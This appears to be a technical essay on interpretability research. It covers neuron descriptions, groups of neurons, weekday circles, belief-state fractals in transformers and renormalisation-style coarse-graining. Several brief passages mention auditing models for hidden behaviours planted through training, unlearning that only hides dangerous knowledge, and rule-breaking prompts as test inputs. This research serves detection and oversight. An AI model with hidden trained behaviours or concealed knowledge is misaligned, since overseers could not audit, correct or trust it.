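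In simulation, a more demanding test, a model read the description and estimated the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers replaced the real values with these estimates. Where the neuron was highly active, the estimates undid 73% as much of the damage from removing it as the best possible replacement could. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible replacement undid 8, a typical description would undo about 6. The agents also used descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do with a description that only fitted the known examples.

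Most of a neuron's influence comes from the highest 3% and the lowest 3% of its activations, where the descriptions are also most precise. This supports Cammarata's decision to give less weight to weak activations, though they may matter more when many neurons are weakly active together.

### What a neuron contributes

Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the residual stream. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron does not mention the name. The neuron adds "John" through negative activations, so the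 name corresponds to −w, where w is the neuron's output weight vector.

Shone and Dunlap tested three common objections to studying neurons. The first is that a neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still respond to unrelated inputs, as the "John" neuron does with its two very different triggers, but those inputs often lead to a single kind of output.

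In this respect a neuron is a real coarse unit. Its output has the form a·w whichever trigger produced it, so a later layer that receives only this output can't distinguish the program from the Gospel. Elhage and colleagues' toy models lost a distinction in a similar way when they merged two features into one direction. Other neurons can still carry the subject of the question, so the model as a whole need not lose the distinction between the program and the Gospel.

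The second objection is that a concept may have different directions in different layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This would make it easier to form groups that span several layers, because researchers could add up the neurons' contributions to one direction. That total would have no clear meaning if the directions changed at every layer.

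The third objection is that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, and the model recalls it through several readable paths. Spreading a fact this way might create a larger unit. Suppose that five neurons each add 1 to the evidence for an answer, and the model gives the answer if the total is at least 3. Removing any two neurons doesn't change the answer, but removing any three does. The total predicts the outcome regardless of which neurons supply it. Real neurons might have other effects that differ, so researchers would still have to test the total by varying each neuron's share of it.

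### Text unlike the examples

Descriptions of neurons are most useful if they still hold on new inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's results extend beyond the texts used to produce them. The post suggests tests on gibberish, on prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, on the system prompts that set a model's behaviour, and on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation of a model's behaviour should be more informative than just reading the prompt.

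A prompt that invents a rule linking meaningless symbols would be an especially good test, because knowing a neuron's usual topic may do little to explain how the model applies the rule. The model might use attention, or neurons that respond to the position and repetition of words.

Some experiments on altered models come closer to the test that the post asks for. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that had been added to a model through further training. The paper also studied models that had supposedly forgotten dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour. They detected harmful text better than searches for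 keywords or similar text, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons can therefore be informative on text other than that used to describe them, but a method that learns its own direction may still be better at a particular task.

### How much combinations matter

Reactions to Cammarata's essay differed mainly on how much readable neurons would explain. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because a person can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them produce an answer. Cammarata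 considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Combinations of neurons clearly matter in some networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an early image classifier. In one layer, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variation in activity, while the same share required 2,782 neurons. This comparison favours the components, which are chosen to capture as much variation as possible. But in most layers, removing the leading components also reduced the classifier's accuracy more than removing the most variable neurons, and human participants in a study found the components easier to interpret. AlexNet has an old design, so Cammarata could reply that better-designed networks have clearer neurons, but the result still shows that neurons are not always readable.

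The comparison with sparse autoencoders supports the opposite conclusion. 高 reports that, in Cammarata's work, dictionary features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. The dictionary size could explain some of this difference, so a fair comparison would need to vary it.

### Building features from groups of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, take a position between neurons and dictionaries. Their features are groups of neurons that tend to be active together. To find them, they run a model on many texts and record the activations of one MLP layer in a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. They then approximate the table as a product of two smaller ones:

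A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, which specifies how much of each neuron to include. Each column of Y lists how strongly the features are present on one token. The entries of Y can't be negative, so the method can only add features to a token's activity. The entries of Z can be negative because neuron activations can be, so two features with opposite signs on a neuron can partly cancel there. The method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation because only one of the two tables has to be nonnegative.

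The researchers choose the number of features, k, in advance. An algorithm improves Z and Y in turn until their product is close to A, and keeps only the largest entries in each column of Z so that each feature involves few neurons. Because each neuron i adds its own fixed vector vᵢ to the residual stream, a feature z has a definite output direction:

f = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …

Every direction here comes from the model's own weights, whereas an autoencoder trained on the residual stream learns its directions from scratch. Y records which tokens gave rise to each feature.

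Shafran and colleagues tested features from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with k between 100 and 400. A language model described each feature and wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. The score was

S = log(average similarity on fitting sentences / average similarity on neutral sentences)

where similarity is the highest cosine similarity between the feature and the activations on any token in the sentence. If the averages are 0.3 and 0.15, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. More than three-quarters of the features had positive scores. This is a low standard, since any score above zero counts, but the features generally did at least as well as those of large published autoencoders and better than autoencoders of the same size trained on the same data.

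The researchers also amplified each feature while the model continued the words "I think that". They tried seven strengths and both signs, with eight continuations for each, and had a language model rate how clearly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The new features steered the text better than the autoencoders' features did, and better than a standard method that takes the difference between average activations on labelled examples with and without a concept. Each feature's score came from its best setting, so the results measure how well it can steer after a search, not its effect at its natural strength.

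### A hierarchy from repeated factorisation

To look for larger groups, Shafran and colleagues applied the same method to the features themselves. If the first step gives Z, the second approximates it with fewer features:

Z ≈ Z′Y′

In their experiments, features for JavaScript and Python combined into a feature for programming, which they describe as the inverse of feature splitting. Features for the days of the week shared a core set of neurons, while other neurons were specific to particular days and promoted or suppressed them.

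A small example shows how the second step works. Suppose that a layer has three neurons, one for programming in general, one for JavaScript and one for Python:

| Feature | Programming neuron | JavaScript neuron | Python neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Python | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Best single replacement | 2 | ½ | ½ |

If the two original features have strengths y₁ and y₂, the replacement has strength y₁ + y₂. It represents the programming neuron exactly but divides the remaining activity equally between the other two. With output vectors v_J and v_P for the JavaScript and Python neurons, the part it leaves out is

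½(y₁ − y₂)(v_J − v_P)

Whether the group is closed depends on what later layers do with this difference. It probably doesn't matter for a later neuron that distinguishes programs from recipes, but it does for one that predicts "function" in JavaScript and "def" in Python. The shared neurons give the group a basis in the network, but whether it is an adequate unit depends on the purpose.

The method combines units into larger ones twice, using the same operation each time. This repetition doesn't show that the network is self-similar, because the researchers chose to repeat the operation, and it returns a smaller set of features whatever it starts from. The levels also don't act on one another. Substituting the second approximation into the first gives A ≈ Z′Y′Y, which again describes the same activity in the same layer, with no nonlinear step between levels.

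Shafran and colleagues' features could still help researchers look for a law relating groups of neurons. Researchers could factorise two successive layers, give each group a value, and fit a rule that predicts the second layer's values from the first's. They could then repeat this with larger groups and compare the rules. Each rule would have to hold when the proportions within a group change, and account for attention, which brings in information from other tokens.

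### Splitting the weights instead

Activations depend on the text that researchers choose, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. This is one reason to look for units in the weights. In June 2025 Goodfire listed Bushnaq and colleagues' *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* among its research. Their method, stochastic parameter decomposition, writes each table of weights as a sum of simple parts:

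W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads one direction, v, and writes another, u. The method trains the parts so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. To check that the others are unnecessary, it reduces them by random amounts and requires the output to stay nearly the same. This is a stricter test than removing them, because if two parts cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, but reducing one more than the other changes the output.

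Parameter decomposition could complement the study of neurons. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects no single method to be enough. He considers MLP layers fairly sparse and tractable already, and sees parameter decomposition as a tool for attention, which the neuron studies leave mostly unexplained. It might also help with neurons that have several modes, because it could separate the weights behind each mode. Parts of the weights that a network always needs together would then be candidates for larger units, even if they belong to different neurons or layers.

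## Concepts stored as shapes: a circle and a fractal

Every unit so far, whether a neuron, a feature or a group, has had a strength given by a single number, but some concepts may need more than one. The days of the week form a cycle, so a number that rises from Monday to Sunday would put those two neighbouring days at opposite ends. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days as points around a circle, in order.

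### The weekday circle

On a circle of radius 1 with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78), so the first coordinate alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Engels and colleagues count a shape as a true two-dimensional feature only if no rotation of its axes splits it into two features that vary independently, or into features that are never active together. For GPT-2's weekdays, they found that the two coordinates shared about 0.95 bits of information even at the rotation that made them most independent.

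The researchers found the circle with a sparse autoencoder. Two features would be enough to describe the circle's plane, but the autoencoder would usually need both to describe a day. Its training penalizes active features, so it tends to learn many features that point to different parts of the circle. The researchers therefore grouped features with similar directions, rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time, and looked for shapes in the result. They scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on how hard they were to split. Weekdays ranked 9th, years of the 20th century 15th and months 28th. Few other groups had shapes the researchers could interpret, and they were unsure whether such shapes are rare or their method misses them.

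To find out whether models use the circles, they wrote problems such as "Two days from Monday is".

| Model | Weekday problems solved | Month problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so a model can have the shape without being able to calculate with it. In the other two models, the researchers moved the starting day's point to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answers indicated that the angle encodes the day. Unlike suppressing a whole group, moving the point changes the two coordinates in different proportions, so these results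 are good evidence that later layers use the coordinates together.

Moving a point on the circle changes the model's answer, but this is weaker evidence that the *order* of the days matters. The answer would still change even if the model arranged the days arbitrarily and looked up the answer for each one. If the order is part of the calculation, adding two days should work like rotating the point by two-sevenths of a turn. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama instead reasons about cycles with ordinary base-10 addition. Later layers may therefore use the circle to identify the day in the prompt but not to add days.

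### Seven points or a continuous ring

A curved feature need not change much about how researchers study networks. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) argues that the important kind of linearity is that features add together and that a stronger feature lies farther out in the same direction. Researchers can then treat each point on a circle as a separate one-dimensional feature. The reason to treat the circle as a single feature would be continuity, for example if the point for "midnight on Tuesday" lay between the points for Tuesday and Wednesday.

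Engels and colleagues found some evidence of this. In Mistral, "very early" moved a day's point towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were small. Clock times moved a point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size.

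They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day's point halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This suggests that the model represents the time of day mostly outside that plane.

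When Gupta and colleagues moved the point around the circle at a constant speed in an early layer, the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. The output changed more smoothly when they did the same in a late layer, which may explain why earlier experiments seemed to show a continuous ring. Part of the step-like pattern came from the weekday words among the possible outputs, though a weaker version remained without them. They also took sentences from the web and swapped in each of the seven days. After they removed the shift that each sentence caused in all seven days' points, the points formed seven clusters.

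These results suggest that the day is a better coarse variable than the exact angle, because small movements around each day have little effect on later layers. Weekdays are discrete, so continuous concepts such as colour or temperature could behave differently.

### What a sparse autoencoder does to a shape

Suppose a circle lies far enough from the origin that both coordinates of every point are positive. Monday might be at (3, 2), Tuesday at (2.6, 2.8) and Wednesday at (1.8, 3). A dictionary with one feature for each coordinate can describe every day exactly, but it uses both features each time. A dictionary with seven features, each pointing to a different day, is just as exact and needs only one active feature at a time.

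*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for curves and surfaces in general, called manifolds. In the first solution, called "capture", a small, fixed group of features describes the whole shape. In the second, called "shattering", each feature covers a separate piece. Between them is "dilution", in which many redundant features cover overlapping pieces. In tests on artificial data with known shapes, dictionaries captured the shapes best when they could use about four features at a time.

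Autoencoders trained for Llama 3.1 8B mostly diluted the shapes by spreading each one across many features. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of autoencoder and measured how well a limited number of features could rebuild the shapes for concepts such as years and colours. The reconstructions kept improving as they allowed more features, well past the number of dimensions each shape needs. For years, some features responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others indicated the decade.

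The dictionary features that together rebuild a shape can look unrelated. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve of words arranged by how closely they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" at one end to "wire" at the other. The features that rebuild this curve include one labeled "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and others labeled as statistical correlation and triangle sides. Someone who read only these labels would not guess that the shape concerns how words end. This problem differs from a general concept splitting into specific ones, because no single feature in the list stands for the rhyme.

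It may also explain why dictionaries trained from different random starting points have different features. Bhalla and colleagues point out that a curve can be divided into pieces in many equally good ways. Some of the features that Peng and colleagues failed to match between dictionaries might therefore be different pieces of the same shapes rather than rare atoms.

To put the pieces back together, Bhalla and colleagues borrowed the Ising model from physics, where it describes magnets. Each feature i has a value sᵢ of 1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, and the probability of a pattern of activity is

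P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum covers every pair of features. hᵢ accounts for how often a feature is active. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for the other features. It should therefore be positive between features that capture a shape together and negative between features for separate pieces. Grouping features by strong values of either sign recovered known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

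Because these features all come from one layer, like those in Li and colleagues' lobes, Jᵢⱼ only describes a pattern in their activity, even though the formula looks like a law of interaction. The features for Monday and Tuesday aren't active together because a word names only one day.

### Relations between features

A complete description of a network has to include these shapes as well as a list of features. Superposition explains how a space can hold many features, but not why the weekdays are in order. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* uses a thought experiment about a perfect dictionary, in which every feature has an accurate description. If each feature were given a new random direction, almost at right angles to the others, the same features would be active on the same texts, but the days would no longer be in order, and the rest of the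 model might be unable to use the activations.

The argument shows convincingly that a list of features leaves out structure, but not how much of that structure the model uses. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that patterns in the training data can produce circles, much as Nava and Wyart found for hierarchies. Apollo Research also considers the less radical possibility that describing the features and their correlations is enough. The clearest test would be to rearrange the directions in a real model and retrain only the layers that use them. If a task depends on the order of the days, it should then be harder for those layers to learn.

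### Beliefs as points in a triangle

A shape can also represent a model's uncertainty. Suppose a process called a hidden Markov model has three hidden states. At each step it emits a token (A, B or C) and may move to another state. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each state, and these three probabilities make up the observer's belief. Because they add up to 1, every belief is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities.

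Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that a transformer trained on such tokens would represent the ideal observer's beliefs. If the current belief is the row vector η and the next token is x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

The entry of T(x) in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. For the token A in their main experiment, these probabilities are:

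| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| State 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| State 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of ⅓ for each state and then sees A. Adding up each column and multiplying by ⅓ gives (0.283, 0.025, 0.025). The sum of these numbers, ⅓, is the probability of seeing A, and dividing by it gives the new belief, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A would raise the probability of state 1 to about 0.975.

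### Why the beliefs form a fractal

The next table shows what happens when observers with three different beliefs all see B, which is most likely in state 2.

| Belief before B | Belief after B |
|---|---|
| (0.850, 0.075, 0.075) | (0.355, 0.593, 0.052) |
| (0.075, 0.850, 0.075) | (0.013, 0.975, 0.013) |
| (0.075, 0.075, 0.850) | (0.052, 0.593, 0.355) |

The beliefs on the left form a triangle. Those on the right form a slightly squashed triangle near the corner for state 2, with sides less than half as long. Seeing A or C shrinks the triangle in the same way towards one of the other two corners.

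Let S be the set of beliefs that an observer can reach after a long sequence, and let f_A, f_B and f_C be the updates for the three tokens. Every belief in S came from an earlier belief in S through one of these updates, so

S = f_A(S) ∪ f_B(S) ∪ f_C(S)

The set S consists of three smaller, distorted copies of itself. Each copy contains three smaller copies, and so on without end, which makes S a fractal. The latest token determines which of the three largest copies contains the belief, the token before it determines which smaller copy within that one, and older tokens determine the belief's position at ever finer scales.

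### Finding the fractal in a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token of this process. The model saw up to ten tokens at a time and never saw the hidden states. The researchers calculated the ideal belief b for every possible input and used linear regression to predict it from the final residual stream a:

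b ≈ Wa + c

The predicted beliefs reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02. If each level of copies is about half the size of the one before, errors of this size would blur the pattern after five or six levels.

A regression with 64 inputs can sometimes fit a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran several controls. Fitted on 20% of the data, the regression still reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it was not just a result of the model's design.

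The same fractal could also appear if the model represented only the probabilities of the next token, because in this process those probabilities determine the belief. Shai and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on a process that repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 only if exactly one of the first two is 1. Here, different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The close match appeared only when the researchers combined the residual streams of all the layers.

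This is good evidence that transformers can represent more than they need to predict the next token. But the second process has only 36 possible beliefs, and a finite set of points is not a fractal. The fractal appears only in the other experiment, which cannot distinguish beliefs from next-token predictions.

Shai and colleagues also did not test how the model calculates its beliefs. The formula calculates each belief from the previous one, but a transformer could instead use attention to calculate each belief from all the earlier tokens. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes attention as moving information within the space of beliefs to build this geometry. It also notes that recurrent networks, which do pass a state from one token to the next, have the same geometry. Beliefs therefore describe well what both kinds of network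 represent, even though the networks may calculate them in different ways.

### Several beliefs at once

The main experiment in *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) ran five processes in parallel, each with three hidden states. Each combination of their outputs became one of 432 tokens, and nothing in a token indicated that it had five parts. Representing beliefs about every combination of hidden states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while representing beliefs about each process separately would take only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the model's activations, and the five beliefs lay in planes almost at right angles to one another.

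The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes the five beliefs depend on each other, so representing them separately loses information. The models still learned roughly ten dimensions first and added more only later in training. This preference for separate parts makes each belief a plausible module. But the modules are all at the same level, and the experiment did not combine them into larger units or measure how one affects another.

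In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used text closer to real language. While Gemma 2 2B wrote ordinary-looking text, Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated feature directions, which were assigned places on an imaginary ring. At each token there was a 5% chance of switching to one of the two neighbouring directions. A smaller transformer was then trained on about 100 million tokens of this text. A linear regression on its residual stream predicted the ideal beliefs about which direction was active with an R² of 0.49. But a model trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven scored 0.41 on the same test, so most of the result does not depend on learning the ring.

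The ring had a clearer effect on how the model arranged the eight directions. Jerpelea averaged the model's activations for each direction, using only text from before the first switch so that traces of a neighbouring direction could not create a circular pattern. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a circle, the true order fitted these averages best. In two control models, the true order did not fit unusually well. The model had therefore learned a circular arrangement from the order in which the directions followed one another in text. Something similar could explain the weekday circle.

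Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for beliefs in an existing language model, Gemma 2 9B, where nobody knows the hidden variables in advance. Levinson grouped dictionary features and looked for groups whose activity filled a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions. Because such a shape can also appear when each feature covers a different piece of a concept, Levinson checked whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of 13 candidates passed this test on at least one set of examples, and none of three random groups did.

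Only one of the five also did well when Levinson steered the model towards the shape's corners. That one seemed to distinguish first, second and third person, but a language model could hardly recognise text from the second-person corner. Its overall steering score was 0.42, compared with 0.36 for one of the random groups. The comparison with single features is fairly easy to pass, because a position consists of several numbers. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and it concerns triangles, not fractals.

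### What repeats at smaller scales

The fractal is a self-similar set of possible beliefs. At any moment the model's belief is a single point in it, and the other points are beliefs that other sequences would have produced. The three smaller copies within the fractal are therefore sets of possible beliefs, not small units that combine into a larger one. "Scale" here refers to how much two beliefs differ, which depends on how recently their sequences differed. It does not refer to the number of features or neurons in a unit.

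The pattern also comes from the process that generated the data. Any system that accurately represented the ideal beliefs linearly would contain the same fractal, whatever its parts and however they interacted. None of these experiments tested whether groups of units of different sizes interact by the same kind of rule. Shai and colleagues expect natural language to produce fractal-like patterns too, but left this to later work. They also note that the hidden states of natural language would need more dimensions than a residual stream has, so a model would have to compress its beliefs.

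Fractal measurements of a network's weights have a similar limitation. *Neuron-based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models* (2024) treats a language model's neurons as connected points in a network. Methods of this kind count how many neurons lie within a distance r of a given neuron. If the count grows in proportion to r^D, then D is the fractal dimension around that neuron, and a multifractal analysis describes how D varies across the network. These measurements summarise how the connections are arranged at different distances, but not how a group of neurons responds to other groups.

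Another approach treats a table of weights as an image and estimates its fractal dimension by counting how many boxes of each size it takes to cover the pattern. But the neurons in an ordinary layer have no natural order. Shuffling them and rearranging the next layer's weights to match leaves the network's function unchanged, but it changes the image and may change its fractal dimension.

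## When a coarse description can stand on its own: renormalisation and causal abstraction

The fractal in a transformer's beliefs is a repeating pattern, but in some physical systems the law governing how the parts interact repeats from one scale to the next. Physicists study these systems with renormalisation, which takes only a few lines of algebra in the simplest case, a row of tiny magnets.

### A law that survives coarse-graining

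Each magnet, or spin, points either up (s = 1) or down (s = −1). This is the Ising model that Bhalla and colleagues used to group features, except that each spin interacts only with the two beside it, and every interaction has the same strength, K:

P(s) ∝ exp(K Σ sᵢsᵢ₊₁)

A larger K makes neighbours more likely to agree. When K = 1, they agree 88% of the time.

Now remove every second spin, by adding up the probabilities for its two possible directions. A spin t that sits between s₁ and s₃ contributes the factor exp(Kt(s₁ + s₃)). Adding the factors for t = 1 and t = −1 gives 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ agree, and 2 if they differ. The only trace that t leaves is therefore a tendency for its two neighbours to agree, and a direct coupling K′ between them would have exactly the same effect if e^(2K′) = cosh 2K. This is equivalent to

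tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

The remaining spins form a chain that obeys the same law with a weaker coupling. This shorter chain gives exactly the right probabilities for the remaining spins, without needing the states of the removed spins. Few systems are both closed and self-similar this strictly.

Suppose a weak outside field also pushes every spin upwards, which adds h Σ sᵢ to the exponent. While h is small, each round of removal multiplies h by about 1 + tanh 2K. The table starts with K = 1 and h = 0.01.

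| Spins left | Coupling K | Neighbours agree | Field h |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 88% | 0.010 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.66 | 79% | 0.020 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.35 | 67% | 0.037 |
| 1 in 8 | 0.11 | 56% | 0.059 |

Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under coarse-graining and irrelevant if it shrinks. Here the field is relevant and the coupling is irrelevant, so someone who looks only at widely spaced spins can ignore the coupling but not the field.

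The law changes form on a square grid, where each spin has four neighbours. With K = ½, removing one spin couples every pair of its neighbours with a strength of about 0.17 and adds a new term of about −0.05 for all four at once. Further rounds of removal produce couplings over longer and longer distances. A physicist can delete these, but the coarse description is then only approximate. So even when identical parts follow one simple law, the coarse description may need a different one.

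### From magnets to networks

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues propose to adapt renormalisation to neural networks, without claiming that networks are renormalisable in the physicists' strict sense. Their method would start from a set of features, a scale with a cutoff, and some behaviour to preserve within a stated error. It would return a smaller set of features, a ranking of their relevance, and a limit on how much the discarded ones could matter.

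Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of scale, one of which, implicit scale, belongs to the network itself. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages, are the clearest example, because broad shapes survive more noise than fine textures. When a model removes noise that was added to an image, the result may differ from the original in its details but still belong to the same category. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart used artificial data with a known hierarchy to predict that the chance of recovering the original category would drop to zero at a critical point in this process, and they confirmed the prediction on real data.

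When a scale is explicit, it is a property of the researcher's tool, such as the size of a dictionary. Greenspan and colleagues see feature splitting as a change of resolution. A feature for scientists in a small dictionary becomes separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger one, much as a smudge of light becomes several stars in a better telescope.

This comparison is only partly convincing. The shorter spin chain is calculated from the longer one, but researchers train each dictionary separately, so the small dictionary's features need not be functions of the large one's. The experiments on splitting also found large dictionaries that combine simpler concepts, and a general feature that nearly vanished at one size and returned at a larger one. Greenspan and colleagues allow for such complications. They expect a network's natural scale to be more complicated than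 any single setting, and want a tool's resolution to match the finest structure the network has learned.

A harder problem is that networks have no natural notion of distance. Removing a spin from the chain affects only its two neighbours. But a neuron can have weights to every neuron in the next layer, the residual stream carries its output to all later layers, and the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Before grouping "nearby" units, a researcher has to decide what counts as near, which could be neighbouring tokens or pixels, or inputs that the model treats similarly. If the choice doesn't match how the units depend on one another, removing detail may produce many long-range couplings, as it does on the square grid.

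Networks also lack physical units of measurement. After removing detail, physicists rescale what is left so they can compare the new law with the old one. They know how quantities such as length should change, but nobody knows the corresponding principle for a network's features.

### A limit on what the details can do

Greenspan and colleagues most want a coarse description to have separation of scales. A description has this property if changes confined to the discarded detail can move a chosen output by at most a stated amount, ε. This is an approximate form of closure with a guaranteed bound. In the earlier example of a neuron with weights of 1.05 and 0.95, ε is 0.1 when the total is 2.

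Such a guarantee is much stronger than a small average error. Suppose a description leaves out 1,000 features, each of which can move the output by 0.001 in either direction. Together they typically move it by about 0.03 if they vary independently, but by 1 if they all push the same way. The second case may never occur in ordinary text, but an unusual prompt might produce it. Greenspan and colleagues want limits that cover such cases, because dangerous behaviour could otherwise go unnoticed in details that look like noise. They also warn that a feature can shrink under coarse-graining and still have a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour.

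For language models, this is still a research agenda. Greenspan and colleagues call for a toy model of renormalisation, like Elhage and colleagues' toy models of superposition, and for a general tool to succeed sparse autoencoders, but they leave developing both to future work.

The existing results mostly concern simpler systems. An extremely wide network can behave like a Gaussian process, a statistical model that builds its predictions from a fixed set of patterns. Each pattern has an eigenvalue λ, which measures how strongly the model favours it in advance. With n training examples and noise of variance σ², the model learns roughly this fraction of the pattern:

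λ / (λ + σ²/n)

If σ² = 1 and n = 1,000, the model learns about 99% of a pattern with λ = 0.1 and about 1% of one with λ = 0.00001. *Wilsonian Renormalisation of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, which Greenspan and colleagues review, removes the unlearnable patterns step by step and adjusts the noise to compensate. The resulting theory predicts the power laws that the error follows on many real datasets. This is a real use of renormalisation, with a cutoff that comes from the data. But the patterns stay fixed throughout training, whereas a language model learns its features. The result also doesn't describe how one group of features acts on another.

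### Swapping states between inputs

Causal abstraction tests coarse descriptions without needing a notion of distance. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends earlier definitions of consistency between causal models, including Rubenstein and colleagues', and applies them to neural networks. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to part of the network, then intervenes on the matched parts and checks whether the algorithm and the network respond in the same way.

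Their main example is a puzzle about two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂). It then outputs "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

A small network, adapted from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, can solve the puzzle when each object is 0 or 1. Its first layer has four neurons:

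h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄),  h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The sum d₁ = h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair match and 1 if they don't, and d₂ = h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. Later neurons compute

y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

and the network answers "no" if y is above 0.

The hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ together represent B₁, while h₃ and h₄ represent B₂. To test it, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source, then repeats the base run with h₁ and h₂ replaced by their values from the source run.

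| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Source (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | Yes |

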